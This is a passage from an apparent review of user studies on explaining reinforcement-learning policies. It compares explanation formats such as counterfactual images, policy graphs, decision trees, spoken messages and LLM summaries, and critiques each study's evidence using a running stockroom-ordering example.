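Participants could have chosen correctly because of the videos, in which they had watched the unprotected agent fail and the protected one succeed. Every group also saw some explanation, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would have chosen correctly from the videos alone.

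In the 2023 study of counterfactual images, Huber, Demmler and colleagues asked participants which Pacman agent they would send to play for them, once to score as many points as possible and once to survive as long as possible. People who had seen counterfactual images understood the agents better but chose no better than people who had seen only the selected states. The researchers call this a test of calibrated trust, but it measured reliance.

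This is probably because people also have to know which strategy suits the goal. An aggressive Pacman agent can score more by eating ghosts after a power pill has made them vulnerable, but many people expect a cautious agent to score more because it survives longer. They can therefore correctly identify an agent as cautious and still choose it for the wrong task. Saliency maps did not help with this kind of choice either in the earlier study by Huber and colleagues.

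Satisfaction was also a poor guide to understanding. People who saw images from the older method were less satisfied than people who saw none (3.20 against 3.77 out of 5, p = 0.004). People who saw the new images were no more satisfied than those who saw none, even though they understood the agents much better. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the images.

### How closely the explanations match the policies

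Shefin and colleagues tested the fidelity of their graphs over about 2,000 time steps per agent. They measured how often the graph gave the agent's actual action and how much its risk estimates differed from those for the agent itself.

| Agent | Correct actions | Error in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 63.4% | 44.5% |
| Interference, no protection | 42.8% | 43.1% |
| Protected by AdvExRL | 34.25% | 33.2% |
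| Protected by RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% |
| Trained with SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% |

Even in the best case, the graph is wrong about more than a third of the actions. For the protected agents, someone who memorised the whole graph would mispredict about two actions in three. According to the paper's introduction, the error in estimated risk is below 33.5%, but this is true of only one of the five agents.

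A graph this inaccurate could still help someone recognise which areas are dangerous or whether the agent usually reaches its goal, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to intervene at a particular moment. Participants' scores are not a reliable measure of how accurate the graphs are, because participants gave more correct answers about safe agents than unsafe ones even though the graphs were less accurate about the actions of safe agents.

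Local explanations have similar problems. In tests with three Pacman agents, only 46 to 59% of the counterfactual images in *GANterfactual-RL* led the agent to take the intended action, compared with 20 to 28% for the older method. The agents base each decision on the last four frames, but *GANterfactual-RL* alters one frame and repeats it four times, so the test scene contains no movement. A failed image can still point to an object that matters, but it misrepresents what the agent would do.

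Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested whether their combined influence predictors would lead to the same actions as the policy. The combined predictors matched the agent's actions 72% of the time in the simple navigation task and 73% in *Crafter*. In *Crafter*, the combined influences also came within about 3% of the agent's value estimates on average.

Even with this closeness, an explanation can rank actions wrongly, because small differences in value can decide which action is chosen. At a stock of 5, the stockroom's best and worst orders differ in value by only €3.81, or 1.2% of the best order's value. An explanation that reproduces each action value to within 3% could still rank the worst order above the best.

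### Expert ratings of causal graphs

In *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), eight experienced strategy game players rated both an overview and a local explanation of the same agent. The agent played *MicroRTS*, in which two teams gather resources, produce units and fight. Both explanations were causal graphs. The overview has an arrow wherever the number of one kind of unit seems to affect the number of another across many games. The local explanation applies to a single moment and also shows how strong each effect is.

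To find the arrows in the graph, Zhang and colleagues fit a statistical model that uses the values of the other numbers to predict how one number will change. They then vary the suspected cause and hold everything else constant. They keep an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects are in the same direction.

| Average rating (out of 5) | Global graph | Local graph |
|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand what the agents were doing | 4.50 | 4.63 |
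| Was satisfying | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Gave enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |

The local graph's higher ratings don't show that people prefer a narrower view, because the global graph also left out the strength and sign of each effect. One expert specifically missed having this information. Everyone also saw the global graph first. Trust ratings were high, between 4.00 and 4.75, but the researchers collected them only for the local graph.

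The experts also predicted what would happen a few steps later. They were right in eight of eight cases with the local graph, and in four of eight when they could look at earlier states and feature importance scores. With so few answers, the difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.08). The researchers did not test predictions with the global graph.

One expert was puzzled by two arrows in a local graph indicating that more heavy units meant fewer ranged units and vice versa. The expert accepted them as a sensible trade-off after an experimenter explained them. But the same arrows disappear from the global graph when Zhang and colleagues apply a stricter statistical threshold, so an explanation that makes sense to an expert may still rest on weak evidence.

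### Matching the display to the question

The results suggest that designers should start from what the person needs to find out:

| Question | Display with the best support | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which rewards does the agent value most? | reward bars | the bars nearly state the answer |
| Which objects affect its strategy? | counterfactual images | three Pacman agents, uneven exclusions |
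| Why this action and not another? | comparison of the two paths | no significant lead over the map of all states |
| Is this agent safe? | policy graph | no group without an explanation, low fidelity |

The table omits saliency maps because they have not clearly helped on their own with any of these questions. The stockroom manager could use reward bars to see whether the policy gives too much weight to storage costs, but would need an order table or a graph before letting the policy run unsupervised through August.

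None of these studies measured decisions made with the policy's help. Participants described agents, predicted their actions, rated explanations or chose between agents. They never accepted or rejected a recommendation, took over from an agent about to make a mistake, or earned the resulting reward. The researchers also did not record what participants would have done in the agent's place, so the data can't show whether any of these explanations led to appropriate reliance.

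## Does it matter whether the policy is shown as a tree, text, program or speech?

Experiments suggest that the format of an explanation matters even when the information about the policy is the same. People predicted an agent's actions better from a decision tree than from text, although they rated simplified text as more useful. When people acted alongside an agent, short messages helped beginners more than a tree did, and explanations slowed experts down.

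### One policy in three notations

Suppose the designers teach the stockroom policy about street closures. Nobody can buy anything while the street is closed, so a delivery can wait a day. As a decision tree, the new policy looks like this:

```
Is the street closed tomorrow?
├─ yes: order nothing
└─ no: Are fewer than 10 units in stock?
       ├─ yes: order 10 units
       └─ no: order nothing
```

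In sentences, it reads:

> If the street is closed tomorrow, the system orders nothing. If the street is open tomorrow and fewer than 10 units are in stock, it orders 10 units. If the street is open tomorrow and at least 10 units are in stock, it orders nothing.

As a program, it becomes:

```
if closed_tomorrow:
    order = 0
elif stock < 10:
    order = 10
else:
    order = 0
```

All three versions give the same order in every state, but they take different amounts of work to use. With the tree, the manager answers a question, follows one branch and ignores the other. In the text version, each sentence states all its conditions, so the manager may have to read all three sentences to find the one that applies. Someone reading the program has to know that "elif" means "otherwise, if" and that the sequence of the tests matters. If the stock test came first, the program would order 10 units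 on the evening before a closure.

The difference grows with the size of the policy. A full tree with three questions on every path has seven questions and eight outcomes, but the reader answers only three questions to reach an outcome. Writing the same policy as eight sentences that each state all their conditions takes 24 conditions.

Language can also be much shorter than a tree or a program. "It orders 10 units when fewer than 10 are left, unless the street is closed tomorrow" covers the whole policy. But it is just as easy to write "It tops up when stock runs low", which sounds clear but leaves out the threshold the manager needs to work out tonight's order. That omission would be obvious in a tree or a program.

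### Predicting a car's next moves

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared notations using a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each of their 231 participants saw the car's policy in one of four formats:

- a decision tree
- basic text, which a template generated from the tree
- simplified text, with plainer wording and indentation
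- a program made of if-else statements.

The policy was a full tree with three questions on every path. It came from a collection of policies that people had specified, so the car had not learned it. Because all four formats reproduced it exactly, differences in fidelity can't explain the results.

Participants first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. They then watched four short clips, chose the car's next actions from five options each time, and rated their confidence. Afterwards they repeated the prediction task with the explanation in front of them.

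People shown the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people shown the simplified text (p < 0.001), and 1.1 more than people shown the basic text (p < 0.01). These estimates adjust for how well people had predicted without an explanation.

Tambwekar and Gombolay also calculated a score that includes confidence:

score = Σ (±confidence) with the explanation − Σ (±confidence) without it.

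Each correct prediction adds the person's confidence in it, from 0.2 to 1, to their score, and each wrong one subtracts it. Someone who is moderately confident (0.6) about two right and two wrong predictions starts at 0. If they then get all four right and feel very confident (0.8), they score 3.2. People with the tree scored 2.5 points higher than those with the simplified text (p < 0.001), and people with the program scored 1.4 points higher than those with the simplified text (p < 0.05).

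The ratings looked quite different:

| Rating | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | simplified text above the tree (p < 0.05) and the program (p < 0.001) |
| Ease of use | tree and both texts above the program (p < 0.001) |
| Intention to use | simplified text above the program (p < 0.05) |
| Trust | none |

Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people found language more usable than the tree, but only the usefulness ratings favoured text, and only when it was simplified. The program shows more clearly that people's preferences can differ from their performance. People rated it the hardest format to use, yet their scores improved more than those of people who read the simplified text.

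Experience with computer science changed how the formats compared, although only 46 participants had any. Text had a smaller advantage over the program in ratings of usefulness, ease of use and attitude among more experienced people. In the prediction scores, people with little experience did relatively better with simplified text than with the tree (p < 0.001) or the program (p < 0.05). These effects are relative, so text may have been the better format for inexperienced people, or it may only have trailed the other formats by less. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference to any result.

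People whose opening video showed the crash had a worse attitude towards the agent (p < 0.05), although the policy was the same in both videos. Their prediction scores, which measured how well they understood the agent, were no worse. The crash may also have lowered trust, but the data did not meet the assumptions of the test that suggested this.

A smaller experiment, *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), found a similar pattern. Its 30 participants used explanations in language, decision trees and maps of which features mattered. They preferred language to the other two, and needed less time with language or maps than with trees. But they made fewer mistakes in a row with trees than with language (p = 0.001) or maps (p < 0.001). The paper suggests that trees make it easier for people to see why the last decision was wrong and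 immediately correct their idea of the agent.

One response is to choose the format for each person. Silva and colleagues (2024), cited by Tambwekar and Gombolay, found that a system that balanced people's preferences with their performance led to less inappropriate compliance than one that followed preferences alone.

### Reading while playing

People who only have to predict what a car will do can concentrate on the explanation. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on people who had to work at the same time. Participants built a house in *Minecraft* with an agent's help. Only the human could place the 89 blocks and fittings, while the agent gathered materials, made tools and left spare items in a shared chest.

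The researchers designed the agent's policy by hand as small decision trees with four outcomes each. One tree inferred what the human was doing, and another used that inference to choose the agent's next task. The display showed either a status message, such as "Chop Birch Wood", or the full tree with the current path highlighted. The status message gave only the outcome at the end of that path, so the two displays differed in content as well as notation.

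In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and with no explanation. The researchers paused the game every two minutes to ask questions.

| What people had to know | Status message against no explanation | Tree against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening now | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| How the agent makes decisions | better (p < 0.05) | better (p < 0.001) |
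| What the agent will do next | no significant difference | better (p < 0.05) |

The tree was also significantly better than the status message for understanding how the agent makes decisions. Based on these results alone, the researchers would probably have recommended the tree.

In the second study, 30 other people played the game themselves. Each built the house three times, once without explanations and once with each display. They thought they were playing with three different agents, but the policy was always the same. All had at least 20 hours of experience with *Minecraft*, and the researchers divided them into 13 "novices" and 17 "experts" by how fast they had built the house alone.

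Novices finished faster with status messages than with no explanation or with the tree (p < 0.05 for both). The tree gave them no significant advantage over no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without (p < 0.05). They were also slower when the display included the agent's guess about what they were doing than when it showed only how the agent chose its own tasks (p < 0.05).

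Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading the display took experts more time than it saved, because they already knew roughly what a helpful agent would do. The harm from the extra information fits this explanation. However, the researchers decided to split the participants only after noticing two clusters in the data, and the groups are small. But they based the split on times recorded before anyone had seen an explanation, so the explanations could not have affected who counted as an expert.

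Build time reflects decision quality more closely than a prediction score does, because it depends on what people did with the information. But it doesn't show how they relied on the agent, for example whether they stopped gathering wood once they knew the agent was doing it.

People's ratings would have been a poor basis for choosing a display. Novices and experts gave similar ratings, and on average they rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent, closer to them and a better teammate than the agent without explanations. Trust also rose with the tree, but only among the 15 people who did not see the agent's guesses about them. Yet the tree didn't make novices or experts faster. In Solomon and colleagues' study of policy updates, satisfaction ratings also didn't show which display helped.

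### When the agent speaks

Speech could avoid the problem of reading during play, because people can listen while they watch the game. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested this in the cooking game *Overcooked* with a two-level learned policy. Its manager picks one of twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and its worker chooses the movements to carry it out.

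The manager's choice provides a ready-made explanation. In a pilot, the researchers displayed every choice, but people found the constant stream of messages overwhelming. The final version produced a message only when

- the human was in the agent's way,
- the agent was about to do something essential for finishing a soup,
- the agent had walked a certain distance since the last message, or
- the manager had switched to a new subtask.

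The messages followed templates such as "Now I'll" plus the subtask, and were at least six seconds apart. Fourteen people read them as text at the bottom of the screen, ten heard them in a synthetic voice, and fourteen got no explanations. Everyone played four 80-second games.

| | No explanation | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average game score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per game | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
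| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

People who had explanations averaged 114 points, compared with 125 for people who didn't, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). The study could reliably detect only large effects. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4, so explanations could have lowered scores considerably or had no effect. The comparison between text and speech is even less precise. How demanding people found the task did not differ significantly between speech and text.

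Fernandes and Sardinha take the faster rise in scores with explanations (p = 0.087) as a sign that explanations help people adapt to the agent. But the scores may have risen faster because they started lower. Based on the averages and rates of improvement, scores appear to have risen from about 100 to about 128 with explanations, and from about 118 to about 132 without them. The messages may have distracted people in the first game, leaving them to catch up later, or the groups may have differed by chance.

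The result for the bond is stronger. It remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 13 ratings (p = 0.003, threshold 0.0038). People who heard the agent felt less close to it than people who read its messages (p = 0.017) and people who had no explanations (p < 0.001). The last two groups did not differ significantly.

Fernandes and Sardinha think the agent seemed to break its promises. When a teammate says "I'll get the soup", people take this as a commitment and plan around it. But the manager doesn't plan ahead. It chooses a subtask again at every time step, ten times a second, which means about 60 choices in the shortest gap between two messages. So the agent could say it would get the soup and then go for an onion. One person who read the messages noticed that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another. People who heard the messages would almost certainly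 have noticed too.

In the stockroom, the equivalent would be a system that announces "I'll order 10 units tomorrow" and then orders nothing because few customers came. The policy would have worked correctly, but the message left out the condition "if fewer than 10 are left." A decision tree includes such conditions automatically, whereas a short status message usually omits them.

The *Minecraft* study gives this account some support. Its agent finished each task before choosing the next, so its status messages stayed true for longer, and people felt closer to the agent when they saw the messages. But the two studies differ in many other ways, including the game and the medium.

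The weaker bond has other possible explanations. Some people with text did not notice the messages until later games, so text may have done no harm only because people overlooked it. The synthetic voice also varied with each person's browser, and an unpleasant voice could have lowered the ratings by itself. With only ten people in the speech group, a few who disliked the voice would affect the result. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same voice to two agents, one that can abandon an announced plan and one that always completes it.

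Fernandes and Sardinha would rather change the policy than abandon speech. They propose a manager that commits to each subtask for longer, and an agent that models what the human is trying to do. Some participants wanted the agent to respond to them as well as announce its own actions, for example by asking them to get out of the way.

### Summaries written by language models

The texts in these experiments came from templates or from the researchers. A language model can write freer explanations without a template for every situation, but it may also add false claims.

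One way to limit this is to give the language model a decision tree to work from. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains a tree to imitate the policy, finds the path that leads to the current action, and asks a language model to explain the action using that path. Readers of these explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately and found the explanations as helpful as those by a human expert, but they struggled to spot invented facts.

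Such errors can be common even with the tree. In one test, an expert checked explanations by GPT-4, now an old model, of agents that search every room before clearing rubble. When the agents were pursuing a long-term goal, the explanations identified their general strategy in 90% of 20 cases but the specific goal in only 25%. When GPT-4 was given only examples of the agents' behaviour, without the path, the figures were 40% and 5%.

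Language models can also summarise a whole policy, as an alternative to selected video clips. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, describe a system that

1. runs the policy for 50 episodes,
2. uses fixed rules to describe each observation and action in words,
3. has a language model write ten summaries of the whole record, and
4. picks one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual of the ten.

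An experiment with 192 people compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. The three agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One could see far ahead, one could see only the squares next to it, and one acted at random.

Participants watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour, then rated a text summary and a video summary of it. The text got higher ratings on all eight questions, including those on clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% preferred it.

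In a second task, each participant was given only one kind of summary and had to work out which of three short videos showed the same agent. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). The study found a clear preference for text but no measurable advantage in recognising agents. For the short-sighted agent, people with text were more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

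The test may have favoured video summaries, since people who saw one could compare it directly with the test videos, while people who read text had to imagine the behaviour first. But recognising an agent is easier than judging it, because someone can match "wanders around without a plan" to the right video without knowing when the agent needs help.

The ratings of accuracy are hard to interpret because participants had seen only two minutes of behaviour. Experts provide a better check. In *From Actions to Words*, the 2026 version of the study, researchers experienced in training such agents wrote their own summaries and then judged the points that only the language model had made. The model covered 84% of the experts' points on average, and the experts confirmed 84% of the model's, with partial matches counting half. All the experts rejected one claim, that an agent "frequently checks for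 walls in its path and adjacent tiles". But the experts also watched only two minutes of video per agent, so they could have rejected a true statement about rare behaviour or accepted a false one that looked plausible.

Numbers can also seem to confirm more than they do. The paper cites a 100% success rate to support the statement that one agent "jumps gap consistently", but this rate doesn't show how the agent crossed the gap.

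Many participants liked the text because it seemed to explain the agent's behaviour. One said the agent appeared to turn at random in the video and the summary explained why. Another believed the text had revealed the agent's code, including a rule to turn right at walls. But the language model wrote the text using only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, without access to the neural network that made the decisions. A right-turn rule might describe the behaviour well, but nobody had programmed it, and the network might do something else in a new situation.

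In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) warns that fluent explanations can create a false sense of understanding if they don't reflect what drives the decisions. Admoni and colleagues suggest combining text with clips that demonstrate each claim. This would make it harder for the model to invent behaviour, but clips that match a claim leave out the exceptions, just as *ASQ-IT*'s query system left out failed attempts.

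A stricter check is to turn the text back into rules. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) proposes this for policy explanations written with the help of a language model. For the stockroom, "It orders 10 units when fewer than 10 are left, unless the street is closed tomorrow" translates into a rule that a computer can compare with the policy in every state. "It tops up when stock runs low" can't be checked this way until someone specifies what stock level counts as low.

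## Do people decide better when they are shown more than the next action?

They do in some tasks. Players worked better with an agent when they could see its next few moves, and one well-chosen rule helped people find the best strategy in a planning game. But few experiments have compared such information with a recommended action alone, so it is often unclear how much the extra information helped.

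### A map of what the policy would advise elsewhere

In *ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 28 people played a taxi driver in a simulated city. They earned 10 points for dropping off a passenger and lost 1 for each ten-minute step without a passenger. A neural network predicted how many people would want a taxi in each part of the city, and a learned policy used the predictions to recommend where to drive.

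The ADESSE display covers the city map with arrows. Each arrow shows the policy's recommendation for a taxi in that square, and darker arrows mark squares where the choice matters more, measured as the best action value minus the worst. Colours show how predicted demand compares with the number of taxis available. Drivers can also look up which inputs most influenced the predictions for the squares along the recommended route.

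The arrows resemble the stockroom's order table, but they are all based on predictions for a single moment. An arrow across the city shows what the policy would recommend if the taxi were there now. By the time the driver arrives, the recommendation may have changed.

Each participant played 12 steps with this display and 12 with a set of five saliency maps, one for each kind of input. With ADESSE, people took 27% less time to choose an action (p = 0.007). They also earned an average of 98.2 points, compared with 90.2 with the saliency maps. That difference was not significant (p = 0.08), and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 17, although the abstract presents it as a benefit.

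The evidence on trust is indirect. People gave ADESSE higher ratings on all seven statements about the explanations, including that they "let me know how trustworthy the agent is". Agreeing with that statement doesn't necessarily mean trusting the agent, since the explanations may have shown that it was untrustworthy. Schleibaum and colleagues also recorded how often people followed the advice but did not publish the figures.

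No participants received the advice alone, so ADESSE may have done better either because it helped people or because reading five saliency maps at every step hindered the comparison group.

*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) compared people who received only a recommended action with people who were also told which subgoal the action would achieve. In the stockroom, the second group might see "order 10 so that you probably won't need a delivery tomorrow" instead of just "order 10". People who saw the subgoals performed better and were better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, which is direct evidence of more appropriate reliance. However, the recommendations came from a planning system, which works towards explicit goals. Many learned policies output only actions, so designers would first have to work out which subgoal each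 action serves.

### Seeing an agent's next moves

Someone who shares a task with an agent may need a forecast of its actions more than advice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, tested such forecasts with 87 people in the cooking game *Overcooked*. They trained a separate neural network on recordings of an agent playing with a copy of itself and with other agents. The network predicts the agent's next three actions from the last ten steps of the game. It needs no access to the agent's policy, so designers can add it to any agent, but its predictions can be wrong.

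One group saw the predicted moves as arrows and icons on the screen, another saw random predictions, and a third saw none. Everyone played ten 80-second games, one with each of two agents in each of five kitchens.

In four of the kitchens, people earned significantly more reward with the trained predictor than without it. Random predictions brought no improvement, so the benefit did not come from having arrows on the screen. In the fifth kitchen, the predictions made no significant difference. There, one player could fill the pots while the other served the soup, and their paths hardly crossed.

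The accuracy of the predictions doesn't explain this exception. In the fifth kitchen, the predictions were right 78% of the time for one agent and 83% for the other. In the fourth, they were right only 60% of the time for the first agent, and people still did better when they saw them. Predictions seem to help when the agent could sensibly take several routes and the human might block the one it takes.

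People who saw the trained predictor's forecasts also felt better able to tell what the agent intended. They were no more satisfied with the agent, and their ratings of the teamwork didn't clearly reflect the higher rewards. Wang and colleagues did not measure trust. In their overall tests, they treated the 430 games with each agent as independent, although each person played five of them, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

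The forecast changes with the game, so it avoids the broken promises of the spoken messages in Fernandes and Sardinha's experiment. Because no group in the forecast experiment saw only the agent's next action, the results show that a forecast can help, but not that showing three actions is better than showing one.

### Choosing one rule to teach

People can remember a simple rule and use it without further help, unlike a map or forecast, which has to stay on the screen. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) developed an algorithm that finds such a rule, which they call a tip. *Management Science* later published the work as *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*.

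The algorithm

1. records the decisions people make without help,
2. calculates the action values of the best policy,
3. replaces people's actions with the tip's action wherever a candidate tip applies, and
4. picks the tip that raises the total action value most.

The estimated gain from a tip is

gain = Σ [*Q*(*s*, tip's action) − *Q*(*s*, person's action)],

summed over all recorded decisions to which the tip applies.

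Suppose the stockroom's records show that the manager wrongly ordered nothing on 30 evenings when the stock was 5 and on 5 evenings when the shelf was empty.

| Tip | Mistakes corrected | Loss per mistake | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 10 when 5 units are left | 30 | €3.81 | €114 |
| Order 10 when the shelf is empty | 5 | €31.38 | €157 |

Bastani and colleagues' method picks the second tip, even though the first corrects the most frequent mistake, because the rarer mistake does more harm in total.

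The estimate assumes that following the tip won't change which situations people face, which isn't quite true here. A manager who orders nothing when the shelf is empty will find it empty again the next evening, so following the tip once may prevent several of the recorded mistakes. Bastani and colleagues report that such changes were small in their experiments.

### A kitchen without its chef

To test the tips, Bastani and colleagues had people manage a virtual kitchen. Players assigned chopping, cooking and plating to virtual workers and tried to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each worker was fast at some tasks and slow at others, and players could find out which only by trying. Sometimes it was best to leave a worker idle until a more suitable task came up.

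In the harder version, 1,011 people played two rounds with a chef, a sous-chef and a server, followed by four rounds without the chef. The best possible result without the chef was 34 steps. The players were split into four groups for these rounds:

| Source of the tip | Tip | Reached 34 steps in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | "Server should cook twice" | 19% |
| Earlier players | "Server should cook once" | under 1% |
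| Simpler algorithm | "Sous-chef should plate twice" | under 1% |
| No tip | – | under 1% |

The earlier players had chosen their tip from a list after playing the game. The simpler algorithm looked for actions the best policy takes often, regardless of how much they matter. Its tip was part of the best strategy, but people who received it did worse than people with no tip. Plating comes at the end, when players can no longer save much time, and the tip may have distracted players from cooking, which was the bottleneck.

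People with the main algorithm's tip needed 37.1 steps on average in the last round, significantly fewer than each of the other groups. In their first round without the chef, they did as well as people without a tip did in their fourth. The comparison with the earlier players' tip (p = 0.006) may be less certain than it looks, because the test is one-sided and appears to be based on only about 250 people, although the two groups together had about 500. The gap between 19% and under 1% is too large to be affected by this.

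In an easier version, 1,317 people kept the chef for all three rounds. Of those shown the algorithm's tip ("Chef should never plate"), 35% reached the best possible result in the last round, compared with 24 to 29% in the other groups. The tip made a bigger difference in the harder version, where people had to give up a strategy they had just learned.

People also learned things that were not in the tip. Those told that the server should cook twice became more likely to have the server chop once, which is also part of the best strategy. The tips from the other two sources did not have this effect. A good tip can apparently help people work out the rest of the strategy.

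None of the groups received a recommendation at every step, and anyone who had followed the best policy's recommendations exactly would have finished in 34 steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a tip is better than being told the next action. Tips make most sense when people will have to manage without the policy, or won't follow it step by step.

### Why people rejected a good tip

Over the four rounds without the chef, only 24 to 48% of people followed the algorithm's tip, while 83 to 88% followed the earlier players' tip to have the server cook once. People who received no tip had the server cook once about as often, so most of those who followed the earlier players' tip would probably have done the same without it. The high figure is therefore weak evidence of reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude this kind of coincidental agreement by recording people's first choice,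 before they see the advice.

Lee and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, analysed comments from the 247 people who had received the algorithm's tip. They then had 60 new people play with the same tip and asked what had kept them from using it:

| Obstacle | Players who agreed |
|---|---|
| The tip felt counterintuitive | 65% |
| Following it led to bad results | 57% |
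| Trying it might reduce their pay | 57% |
| It was hard to work into a strategy | 47% |
| They lost track of how often the server had cooked | 38% |
| They weren't sure what it meant | 25% |

The tip seemed wrong because the server needs 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef only 8, so having the server cook a second burger looked like a waste of 4 steps. The benefit comes later, because the sous-chef is free to do other work. A manager who looks only one day ahead would reject the stockroom policy's order of 10 for a similar reason.

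The tip covers only part of the strategy, so players can follow it, still do badly, and abandon it. One player followed the tip by having the server cook twice and needed 41 steps. That player went back to having the server cook once and finished in 38 steps three times in a row. Another player ignored the tip for two rounds, needing 38 steps each time, then tried it and finished in 36 and 34 steps. Both were learning from their results, but the first happened to combine the tip with a poor plan for the rest of the game.

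Players who found the tip counterintuitive, hard to use or harmful to their results were less willing to follow it in the last three rounds (correlations between −0.26 and −0.46). Lee and Sinchaisri asked about these obstacles only after the game, so some players may have named them to justify a decision they had already made. Players who liked rules and structure were more likely to follow the tip immediately (r = 0.30), but this is one of 54 correlations with problem-solving style, and two or three would be significant by chance.

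Some players meant to follow the tip and failed. In the first two rounds without the chef, the intention to follow it was not significantly related to following it, and in the last two the relationship was weak (r = 0.29 and 0.32). When someone doesn't follow advice, researchers can't tell from that alone whether the person rejected it or couldn't carry it out. An explanation of why the tip works might help someone who rejected it, but someone who couldn't carry it out needs practical guidance.

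Players who rejected the tip could still do almost as well, since those whose server cooks only once can finish in 35 steps, one more than the best result. Many sceptics also said the tip had given them new ideas, including 57% of those who thought it was probably flawed but planned to try it and 47% of those who thought it was flawed and didn't intend to follow it.

Nobody in these experiments received a reason for the tip. Lee and Sinchaisri suggest explaining tips better, or describing how other players got from bad results to good ones, but tested neither idea.

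### Advice about the whole or the parts

Designers can teach people a procedure for a whole class of decisions instead of giving advice for one game. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to find optimal decision strategies and turned them into step-by-step instructions. People understood these instructions more easily than the decision aids from the researchers' previous method. In a second experiment, the instructions significantly improved how people planned a road trip and chose a mortgage.

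People who use such an aid rely on a procedure rather than a recommendation for one particular trip or mortgage, so they don't have to judge new advice each time. But if the procedure doesn't suit their situation, they may make the same mistake every time they use it.

General advice could also help simply because it contains more information. Szőcs, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *The Forest for the Trees*, ruled this out by giving two groups equal amounts of information. Their 97 participants chose one of two colours for each of eight squares, which were arranged in four pairs. A rectangle around each pair showed whether its squares matched. The reward depended on both the squares and the rectangles, and people had 20 tries per round to find a good combination.

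An AI adviser learned from each person's choices and made a suggestion on every try. For 52 people, it suggested the colours of all four rectangles but no squares (high-level advice). For the other 45, it suggested the exact colours of two pairs of squares (low-level advice). Either kind narrows the 256 possible combinations to 16.

Everyone played three rounds without the adviser, then six with it, then three more without it. With the adviser, people who received high-level advice scored 3.0 points more than those who received low-level advice (p = 0.013). The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed the advice (p = 0.987), although the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. People seem to have benefited more from high-level advice when they followed it, because they found good colours for the individual squares themselves.

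People who later received low-level advice had scored higher in the rounds before the adviser appeared. The 3.0-point lead is adjusted for this difference, so the lead in actual scores was smaller. A group that starts badly by chance also tends to catch up without help. Neither group showed a clear advantage once the adviser was gone.

People given low-level advice reported following it less than the others did, but their behaviour was about the same, so self-reports were again a poor measure of reliance.

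The experiment has limited relevance to policy summaries. The high-level advice was a partial solution to the current problem and did not show how a policy behaves in other situations. In the experiment, unlike in the stockroom, a choice affected later tries only through what the person and the adviser learned from it. Szőcs and colleagues expect low-level advice to be more useful in areas with many irregularities, such as learning a language.

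### Taking bad options away

An alternative is to remove the poor options without explaining anything. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* describes a system that does this using an AI agent's action values. The system rescales the values so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0, then adds a small random bonus to all but the highest. It keeps the highest-valued action and any others within a threshold ε of it, and the person must choose from these. With ε = 1, every action stays available, and with ε close to 0, usually only the highest-valued action does.

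Suppose the stockroom used this system with ε = 0.5 and no random bonus, rescaling the values separately for each stock level:

| Stock | Order | Rescaled value | Loss compared with the best order | Available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 10 units | 1 | €0 | yes |
| 5 units | 5 units | 0.34 | €2.50 | no |
| 5 units | nothing | 0 | €3.81 | no |
| 0 units | 10 units | 1 | €0 | yes |
| 0 units | 5 units | 0.64 | €11.31 | yes |
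| 0 units | nothing | 0 | €31.38 | no |

The system would block a mistake that costs €2.50 and allow one that costs €11.31, because it compares each loss only with the worst possible loss at the same stock level. Designers could avoid this by setting the threshold in euros. The researchers suggest that a different threshold for each state might work better.

The researchers tested the system on 1,600 people who fought a simulated wildfire on a map of 100 tiles. At each step, players chose a burning tile to extinguish, and the system faded out the tiles they were not allowed to choose. Each player completed ten games, and the researchers tried several dozen thresholds between 0 and 1.

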